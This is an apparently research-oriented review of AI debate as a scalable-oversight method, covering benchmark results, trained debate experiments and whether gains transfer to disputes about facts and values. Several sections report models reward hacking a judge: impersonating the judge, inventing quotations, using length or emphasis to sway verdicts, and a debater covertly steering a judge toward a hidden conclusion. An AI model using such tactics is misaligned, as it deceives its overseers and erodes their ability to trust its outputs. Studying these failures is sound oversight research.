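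| Task | Debater and judge | Full debate | Solution and one critique | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
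| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the two puzzle pairings and the larger Qwen pairing. It made no clear difference for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pairing. When the judge was given a simpler prompt, consultancy improved for the larger Qwen pairing and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as the safer estimate.

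Most of debate's improvement over consultancy came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. The verdicts for the larger Qwen pairing on code can be reconstructed from the published scores. Of every 1,000 solutions, 737 were right and 263 were wrong. The judge accepted about 162 of the wrong solutions after consultancy and about 87, or a third, after debate. It rejected about 35 of the right ones in both formats.

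Opus 4.5 had the opposite weakness of tending to reject right answers when it saw a solution without any speeches, so debate changed its verdicts mainly by getting it to accept more right answers.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. For the three pairings that improved, judges gave the same verdict after a full debate as after a single critique in 94–99% of cases. In the theory of debate, later rounds narrow a dispute to a single step that the judge can check, but these tasks may not need that. A critic who finds an input on which a program fails has proof that the judge can check at once. The result supports a short procedure of one solution, one critique and one verdict, but it provides little evidence about long arguments that no single fact can settle.

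### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for a property that predicts which pairings improve. They first considered whether a model is better at checking solutions than at writing them. That was true of every pairing, including the two that didn't improve, so it could not explain the difference.

Two conditions did match the results. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. For gpt-oss the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims, because a judge that only summarises the two speeches cannot tell a real counterexample from an invented one.

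To measure how often judges did their own checking, the team reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own derivation. In the three pairings that improved, the judge had done so in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of consultancies, 31% of debates and 16% of cases where it read a single critique. For the smaller Qwen judge, the figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. For both judges, having a critic seems to have replaced their own checking.

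This hypothesis fits the data, but it rests on only five pairings and needs a test on new models. Both conditions held for the same three pairings and failed for the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone is enough. The three pairings that improved were also the most capable.

The June update reports less favourable results for the judges. With the larger Qwen models on code, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably often just agreeing with the critic, although its prompt told it to verify the solution itself. A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 and 0, so this judge made some decisions independently. Questions that mislead the critic also tend to be hard for the judge, which explains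 some of the drop.

If judges mostly adopt the critic's view, debate can make them as accurate as the critic but hardly more so. On questions where experts are wrong, the judges' accuracy then depends on whether the critic knows better than the experts. The two models in each pairing also came from the same family and may make the same mistakes. A commenter on the June update suggested pairing models from different families, and the authors said they would try it.

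### Mathematics and bad labels

On mathematics, debate outperforms consultancy by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing and by 6.4 points for gpt-oss. Its 3.4-point lead for the smaller Qwen pairing is not statistically reliable.

On mathematics, a judge who saw only the solution is a harder baseline than consultancy. Against this baseline, the larger Qwen pairing's lead shrinks to 4.9 points, and full debate is behind by 0.4 points for gpt-oss and 5 points for the smaller Qwen pairing. Much of debate's advantage on mathematics therefore came from consultancy making the judge worse. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that a long one-sided defence led judges to accept wrong solutions. On code and puzzles, by contrast, the three pairings that improved beat the solution-only judge by 15 to 19 points, so the critic clearly helped there.

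Finding suitable questions took considerable work. In the February study, the debaters often disagreed because of faults in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Repairing the set raised the judge's measured accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points, more than debate gained in any of the later pairings.

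The team later dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and Omni-MATH because too many labels were wrong. It kept IMO-AnswerBench, one of its three mathematics sets, after correcting the labels. It also dropped four sets, including the first ARC-AGI, because the models already solved nearly every question with a correct label. Models can therefore seem to have room for improvement on a set when their remaining "errors" are mistakes in the answer key.

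### Is it still debate?

In a comment on the June update, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections, one of them about the metric, macro-F1. Suppose half of all solutions are right and two judges guess at random. A judge who accepts half of the solutions gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% gets 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept, so debate might score higher on macro-F1 even if it didn't help judges tell right solutions from wrong ones.

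Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code, where the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, about one point apart, but the actual scores differed by 14 points. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is zero for any random judge, and found significant gains in the same five pairings. In plain accuracy, debate led by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pairing on code, by about 11 for both puzzle pairings, and by 2.5 and 5.0 for the two mathematics pairings that improved. These results answer the objection about the metric, though the gains in mathematics are modest.

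The other objection was that the procedure isn't adversarial, because the critic may agree with the proposer. This makes the format more like a grader with an assistant than a contest. Elasky and colleagues accept this description. They chose the format because it allows a fairer comparison with open consultancy, and they plan to train models in both this game and a zero-sum one.

If a critic is free to agree with a solution, the judge can learn from its disagreement alone, without following the argument. A critic rewarded for attacking every solution will also attack correct ones, so the judge has to assess what the critic says. The results so far show that an honest second opinion can help a weak judge, but not that the judge could withstand a critic who was trying to mislead it.

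Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, have the models collaborate instead of compete. Two models that disagree about an answer look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after this procedure and 49.2% after standard debate, in which neither model could change its answer. In the setup Jiang and colleagues define, one of the two starting answers is correct, so choosing between them at random would score 50%.

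Their theory explains why a weak judge does well under these rules. If the two models end up agreeing, the judge nearly always accepts their answer. Suppose they agree on the right answer in 60% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 25% and stay divided in 15%. A judge who tosses a coin in the divided cases scores 67.5%, and one who always chooses correctly between the two final answers scores 75%. The judge's ability makes little difference because the models settle most cases by agreeing. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and reasonably well calibrated. If both had learned the same mistake from expert writing, they could agree on it and the judge would accept it.

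The questions came from three expert-level sets, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The sets have answer keys, but the answers are generally not confirmed by a proof or test run, so an error shared by the question writers would go unnoticed.

### Training models to win debates

None of these experiments used models trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on debate outcomes. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters, and it can lead to reward hacking in the same way.

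The Google DeepMind team used questions similar to those in the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the RLAIF baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution. In both versions, the researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy, but not to judge the answers or set the training reward.

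The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was then supervising a model that was better at the task than the judge was.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy rose and then fell. The judge's verdicts also matched the answer key less and less often. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

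| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The model trained on the answer key gives an approximate upper limit. Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and that limit, or 45% of the gap. This share is imprecise because the upper limit comes from a single training run. If the limit were 75.9%, the lower bound of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent evidence.

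Comparing peaks also favors the baseline, because the researchers could use an answer key to find the best moment in each run. Someone training a model on questions without known answers would not know when accuracy had started to fall, and could easily stop too late. For that person, the more useful result is that accuracy stayed up under debate.

### What the players learned

Without an opponent, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, as if someone had already approved her solution. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

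With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she stopped impersonating anyone. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. He also quibbled over wording, such as whether a number was meant to be real or complex, which sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority.

One version of Bob's instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because his reward depended on votes against Alice. Another version told him to give the strongest evidence against her, and it produced the same behaviour. After training, the judge could therefore learn nothing from the fact that Bob objected. The judge was still reliable, which is better evidence for adversarial debate than any experiment in which the critic is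 free to agree.

This result required a limit on Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew long, their length swayed the judge, and he won almost every question. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words kept the game balanced, although at 150 words Bob turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. But a short limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error, such as a flaw in a research proof, which often takes more than 150 words to explain even if the wrong step in an IMO-style solution may not.

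Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check one at a time, her accuracy peaked at a lower level and fell sharply afterwards. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

The judge ruled on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. Even if Bob found a real flaw in her argument, the judge had to consider whether her number was right anyway, and sometimes had to solve the problem on its own. In debate theory, the judge's task is easier because a debater loses for a single wrong step.

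### A weaker judge and a stubborn one

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a handicapped judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first and could seldom have solved the problems alone. Debate again beat the baseline, and this time letting Alice reply to Bob's critique helped. With that rebuttal, the handicapped judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the ordinary judge did without one. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, rebuttals had made no difference, as Elasky and colleagues also found. Alice's reply may therefore help mainly when the judge can't check Bob's critique alone.

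The arguments in these debates were often poor. Bob wrote in capital letters, invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the question. Alice answered in the same style. The judge still returned to the mathematics because of the rebuttal, so the format worked better than the transcripts suggest.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Early in training she sometimes revealed the instruction, writing in one solution, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". She soon ignored it because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model has learned.

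The most discouraging result for disputed questions came from training Bob alone, using the answer key. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. He could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones, but that wasn't enough to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may stick too closely to its first impression. An expert with a long-held mistaken view would presumably be even more stubborn, so a critic who knows the truth could fail for the same reason Bob did.

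### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that trained models to debate mathematics questions in front of a weaker judge. The proposer also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections, and reward hacking got worse. The starting model could already solve most of the questions, so the researchers limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder questions and more capable models, and they think this difference may matter. They had also seen critics dominate debates in their own runs before they set a word limit.

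A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, the judge's verdicts are correct only half the time. But a right answer is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so the reward still pushes the proposer toward right answers. The verdicts would be a poor guide to whether a particular answer was correct.

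The research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposer wrote 50 solutions, and a critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests the proposer also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the solution the judge rated best out of ten, or if the critic submitted the most damaging of ten critiques. This selection imitates some of the pressure of training. Each question took more than 50,000 model calls and about $500, so the main experiment had only 28 questions.

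On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest made the proposer less accurate. Adding a critic removed that effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On ARC-AGI puzzles, critiques and rebuttals both helped. On Lean proofs, where the judge had to predict whether a proof would compile, a critic helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. Letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate on these proofs.

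On average, choosing the most damaging critique made no detectable difference to accuracy compared with using an ordinary one. Arcadia Alignment doesn't treat this as settled, because its estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter and its questions may have been too easy.

One of its examples shows how a critique can be persuasive and partly wrong. A marker starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M points long, and moves to a random neighbour at every step. The task is to find the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposed program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives the correct 20 for the sample case of two arms with two points each. Two critiques used the case of two arms with one point each, where the formula gives 6. One gave 6 as the correct answer too and concluded that the formula matched by accident. After that critique,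 the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The other gave 4 as the correct answer, called the formula wrong, and brought the judge's estimate down to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the second critique was right to reject the formula but had miscalculated the answer.

The correct answer is 5. The marker takes one step to reach an arm, one to return to the centre, and an average of three to get from there to the other arm. The formula is therefore wrong and the judge reached the right verdict, but the critique that persuaded it contained an arithmetic error. Arcadia Alignment presents this critique as a successful counterexample. A researcher who scored only the verdict would miss the error, but a short simulation would expose it.

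Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that the critic and Alice have to train together. In preliminary runs, a critic that stayed fixed while Alice trained did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. The results probably differ because the two methods can detect different things. Arcadia Alignment selects answers to one question at a time, so a proposer can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. Alice's impersonation of the judge was a trick of this kind. Kenton and colleagues also found, in runs with a fifth of the training questions, that learning to win over the judge carried over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics did. A fixed critic may be adequate until the proposer discovers a trick that works on every question, which is likely to happen only in training. Neither team has yet run both methods on the same questions.

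### The missing experts

Nobody in these studies asked experts for their answers, so there are no recorded expert errors for a debate to correct, and the scores can't be converted into a correction share or an overturning share. The answer key to a contest problem or puzzle may contain mistakes, but specialists who examined a mistake would normally agree on how to correct it.

The weak judge stands in for the expert because it is less capable than the debaters. Gemini 3 Flash, which solves one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in eight, is more like a novice with no view of the answer. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' study is a better stand-in because it can solve two-thirds of the problems. But the study does not report how debate changed the judge's answers on the problems it would have got wrong alone.

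Researchers could find out with little extra work. They could ask the judge each question ten times before the debate and select those it gets wrong in the same way nearly every time. These would stand in for questions on which experts are confidently wrong. They could also include an equal number of questions the judge consistently gets right, to measure how often debate leads it to abandon a correct answer. If the debaters came from the same model family as the judge, they might share its mistakes, much as a model trained on expert writing may share the experts' mistakes. Repeating the test with debaters from another family would show how much this affects the results.

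## Whether results carry over to disputes about facts and values

Much of the work that people would like to supervise with debate has no answer key. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent doing a quantitative social science research project. A program can rerun the agent's calculations, but it can't decide whether the agent read the earlier studies fairly or measured the right thing. Debate's success on proofs and code matters for such a project only if it carries over to questions that no check can settle.

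### Why people disagree

People who disagree may have made a mistake in a derivation, as psychologists did with the hot-hand measure. They may lack evidence or have conflicting evidence. They may read the question differently, as many did with the external force in the Navier–Stokes problem. Or they may agree on every fact but want different things.

A check can settle a dispute that rests on a faulty derivation. It can show what the available data imply, but it can't supply missing data. When a question can be read in more than one way, a check can establish the answer under each reading but not which reading to use. It can't settle a difference in values, although it can correct a factual belief that one side relied on.

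A dispute about American courts involves both facts and values. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, was biased against Black defendants. In Broward County, Florida, 45% of Black defendants who were not rearrested within two years had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with such a score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested.

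Both sets of figures were correct, and anyone could recalculate them from the data that ProPublica released. Researchers soon proved that if two groups have different arrest rates, an imperfect score can't treat them equally in all of these ways. Suppose police will rearrest 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a score flags 60% of the people police will rearrest, and 60% of its flags are correct. In group A it flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people police won't rearrest (40%). In group B it flags 20 people, 12 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 8 of the 80 people police won't rearrest (10%).

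| Part of the dispute | Source of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Could an imperfect score have made all these rates equal? | Faulty derivation | A proof that it could not, given the different arrest rates |
| Do arrests reflect actual crime equally well in both groups? | Missing evidence | New data on crimes that led to no arrest |
| Does "biased" refer to wrong flags or to what a flag means? | Different readings | Nothing, but a computation can answer each version |
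| Is it worse to detain someone harmless or release someone dangerous? | Different values | No check |

Experts could disagree on "Is COMPAS biased?" without any of them being wrong, so the question would be useless as a test item. The question about equal rates would work well, because many people expect a fair score to have them.

### Reasons to expect transfer

Errors of reasoning occur in every field. A medical review and a study of basketball can both average percentages carelessly, and a critic who has learned to find that mistake in one may find it in the other. Much of the social science project consists of similar reasoning steps, so debate could be useful there even if it only removed the faulty ones and left people to argue about the rest.

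Judges might also learn to check a critic's claims whatever the subject. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge treated the critic's view as "a claim to verify". A judge could practise this on code, where running a test soon exposes misplaced trust, and then do the same in history or economics. However, some judges in the study stopped checking for themselves as soon as a critic appeared, so the habit may be fragile even within one subject.

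*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) classified the reasons human judges gave for their verdicts in debates about several stories. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence were more often right, but the groups were small and some stories were harder than others. No kind of reasoning protected judges from the biases the study examined, so looking for concrete evidence may help but not be a sufficient defence.

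### Reasons to doubt it

Outside mathematics and code, the judge often has no step to verify. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a drug trial was honest, and one cites a nurse who says the staff altered records. The judge can't rerun the trial and has to decide whether to believe the nurse. The other debater may find reasons to doubt her, but those will often rest on testimony too.

Debaters can also mislead by choosing which true evidence to present. Suppose 16 of 20 studies find that a treatment works and 4 find that it doesn't. If each debater has room for three studies, the judge sees three on each side and may conclude that the evidence is evenly split. The honest debater can correct this by stating the totals, which the judge can check by counting, but this works only if both sides agree on which studies are good enough to include. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*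 notes that in earlier consultancies with a human consultant, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence.

Judges' prior beliefs are another obstacle. Carro and colleagues instructed model judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic before they read a debate on a specific question. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% before the debate to 93% after it with the true belief, and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one, so the debate tended to reinforce whatever the judge already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose, but only from 4% to 20%. An instruction in a prompt is a crude substitute for a belief someone has held for years, so these results may overstate or understate how stubborn a person would be.

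Research on training without debate gives another reason to doubt that results will carry over. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared rewards from a program that verifies answers with rewards from a model that rates them. Models trained on chat questions with the rating model improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models trained on mathematics with the verifier. But training with a verifier soon stopped improving open-ended answers, whatever questions the researchers used. If debate training behaves the same way, practice on checkable questions will carry over only partly to the questions that need debate.

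### Misleading a judge without lying

A debater can win honestly and still use the debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not the question being debated. It can prove its case with evidence that also suggests neglect. For example, if any of ten cracked beams would prove that the bridge is unsafe, the debater could choose to show the one under a blocked drain.

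Holland and colleagues study this mathematically for debate with cross-examination. At each step, Alice reports the probability that a human judge would answer yes to some small question, and Bob may object if her figure is too far off. Alice has to estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules tolerate small errors. She can use that tolerance to signal whether the hidden hypothesis is true, by raising every figure slightly if it is and lowering them all slightly if it is false.

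A small enough shift provably changes Alice's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information that the transcript reveals about the hidden hypothesis grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until little is left to reveal. If the shift is halved, Alice needs about four times as many steps. Even in the case most favourable to her, the shift must be below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, for the guarantee to hold. At that size, the signal would take millions of steps to become clear. A debater writing ordinary prose has far more freedom, because it chooses the examples, the order and the emphasis.

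The paper contains no experiments, and it measures how much information reaches the judge, not whether the judge forms a false belief. But a debater could use the same freedom to suggest neglect where there was none.

Holland and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to let Bob object when Alice's figures lean in one direction over many steps, even if each figure is acceptable alone. By looking at 100 steps together, he can detect a lean about a tenth as large as he could in one step, though this makes more work for the judge. The method requires a correct figure to compare with each report, and there isn't one when Alice chooses between ten cracked beams, since every choice is true and relevant.

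A test that scores only verdicts will miss this problem. That hardly matters for a question about prime numbers, because people are unlikely to draw a wider lesson from the proof. In a public dispute, however, the side impression may matter more than the verdict. Researchers could measure it by asking judges, before and after a debate about whether the bridge is safe, what they think caused the damage.

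### Debates about COVID-19 claims

The most direct evidence on contested facts comes from Rahman and colleagues. They screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. The participants judged 121 claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o, both with access to reference sources, argued for and against a claim over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Each format had 448 sessions.

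The published results make it possible to work out how often judges corrected a wrong first answer or abandoned a right one.

| Judges and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
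| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The study's headline figure of 15.2 points is the difference between mainstream judges' accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of it comes from consultancy making them less accurate. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The evidence is also too weak to show that debate's advantage over consultancy differed between the groups (p = 0.13).

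Debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did, but judges in debates kept more of their right answers, presumably because an opponent was there to answer false arguments. Carro and colleagues' human judges showed the same pattern on other topics. This benefits people who are usually right, but it is less encouraging for disputed questions, where the hope is that debate will correct firmly held mistakes. Experts would often be strongly confident in their mistakes, and judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates corrected such mistakes least often. They corrected 62% of the wrong answers they held with little confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with strong confidence.

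The sceptical judges were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before any debate, so their general views evidently had little effect on their answers to most of these claims. This made the experiment a milder test of prior beliefs than recruiting sceptics would suggest. The mask claim is also much narrower than the public dispute about masks, because laboratory measurements of how well a fabric blocks particles don't settle whether a government should require people to wear masks.

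The answer key consisted of consensus labels, so a judge who correctly rejected a mistake in the published research would have counted as wrong. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so their evidence about human judges comes from one topic.

Carro and colleagues tested a more modest kind of transfer. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic, such as a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s followed by a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question after it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, since people who answered the debated question itself scored 57.6% after the debate. But the 95% interval for the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the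 accuracy expected from guessing. The difference between the two groups was also too imprecise to show that they did equally well, so the result is compatible with full transfer or with none.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

No study appears to have taken a debate method with a separate judge, trained or selected it on checkable tasks, and then tested it on questions whose answers can't be checked. Kenton and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, and they call transfer the most critical open question.

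Liu, Chen and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran the closest experiment, reported in *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026). They trained small models on mathematics problems with known answers. A model first wrote several solutions, then saw two of them together and wrote a new answer. The training rewarded correct answers at both stages. The comparison model received similar training without the second stage. In the tests, several copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. The majority answer counted as the group's answer.

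On a mixture of tasks outside mathematics, including common-sense questions and predictions of which reply people would prefer, the comparison model scored 71.9% before the copies exchanged answers and 70.7% afterwards. The best model with the extra training scored 73.6% before and 73.8% afterwards. It led by 3.1 points after the exchange, but 1.7 of those came from better first answers. Most of the remaining 1.4 points arose because the exchange lowered the comparison model's score but not the trained model's.

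Results were worse for summaries of news articles. Their scores, which measured how closely the wording matched a reference summary, fell after each round of discussion, with or without the extra training. Matching words is a poor measure of a summary's quality, but there is no evidence here that discussion helped. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the gains will carry over to open-ended writing.

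The agents in the study also cooperate. None of them defends a false answer, and no weaker judge has to decide which agent to believe. The study shows that a skill learned on mathematics can help a little with other questions that have fixed answers, but it doesn't test whether a judge can supervise debaters on those questions.

### How to test transfer

Researchers could measure how well results carry over by ranking the same methods on two kinds of questions and comparing the rankings. The methods might include full debate, a single critique, open consultancy, the judge working alone, and the collaborative procedure of Jiang and colleagues. Researchers would rank them by the judge's accuracy, first on disputed questions that a proof or computation settles, then on empirical questions whose answers become known later.

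Replications would suit the second stage. Before a team repeats a published experiment, researchers would ask specialists whether the original result will hold up and how confident they are, then hold the debates and wait for the outcome. Forecasting questions, such as whether a country's inflation will exceed 3% next year, would work the same way. Neither the debaters nor the judge can have memorised an answer that doesn't exist yet. Experts often get such questions wrong. In the study described earlier, where researchers predicted which of two ideas would do better, the majority was right about half the time.

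The methods should use the same models, judges and time limits in both stages. Otherwise, a change in the methods' ranking might come from a different judge rather than a different kind of question. Researchers should also calculate the correction share and the overturning share at each stage, because a method could keep its rank while losing most of its ability to correct experts.

Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match exactly or differ by only one swap of adjacent methods about 4% of the time (5 orders out of 120). A match that close would be fairly good evidence that results carry over. With only three methods, unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in six.

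Ranking the methods reliably also takes many questions. Suppose one method is right on 70% of questions and another on 65%, and their verdicts differ on a quarter of the questions. Researchers would need about 380 questions at each stage to distinguish the two with 95% confidence. Few fields run hundreds of replications in a year, so forecasts would probably have to supply most of the questions.

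The later answers are less certain than proofs. Even a well-designed replication may have only an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so a judge who rightly believed in 100 real effects would appear wrong on about 20 of them. If such errors are unrelated to the methods, they shrink the measured differences between methods without favouring any. Large replications would reduce the problem.

Judging whether a probability of 70% was right takes many forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Rahman and colleagues used it to score judges' confidence in their own verdicts, and the average was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and considerably worse after consultancy.

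If methods ranked in the same order on both kinds of question, developers could choose one by testing on mathematics and code, where answers are easier to check, before using it on empirical questions. A mismatch could also be informative. Rebuttals add little on programming problems, where the judge can verify a counterexample directly, but they might matter a great deal when debaters choose which studies to cite. A developer who relied on the programming results would then drop rebuttals from the debates where they help most.

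### Why value questions have no second stage

In the COMPAS dispute, a county could change the score's threshold and, ten years later, count how many harmless people it had detained and how many dangerous people it had released. Two officials could accept those counts and still disagree about which threshold was better because they weigh the two harms differently, and no later event would show which of them had judged the debate correctly.

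Researchers could measure whether judges agree with one another after a debate, or whether they stand by their verdicts a month later. Either measure would again make consensus the standard for a correct verdict, and persuasive debaters could raise both scores without improving anyone's judgment.

Agreement can mislead even on factual questions. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discuss it. When the panel had to reach a consensus, copies that began in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for the majority. Requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. The researchers could detect this drop because they had an answer key, but on a question of values they would have seen only that the panel agreed.

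Researchers can still test the factual claims within a value dispute. They can also test judges for consistency by telling one group that a treatment saves 90 patients in 100 and a similar group that 10 in 100 die. If the groups reach different verdicts, the wording has influenced them. But both groups could reach the same verdict and still have weighed the lives badly, which researchers have no way to check.
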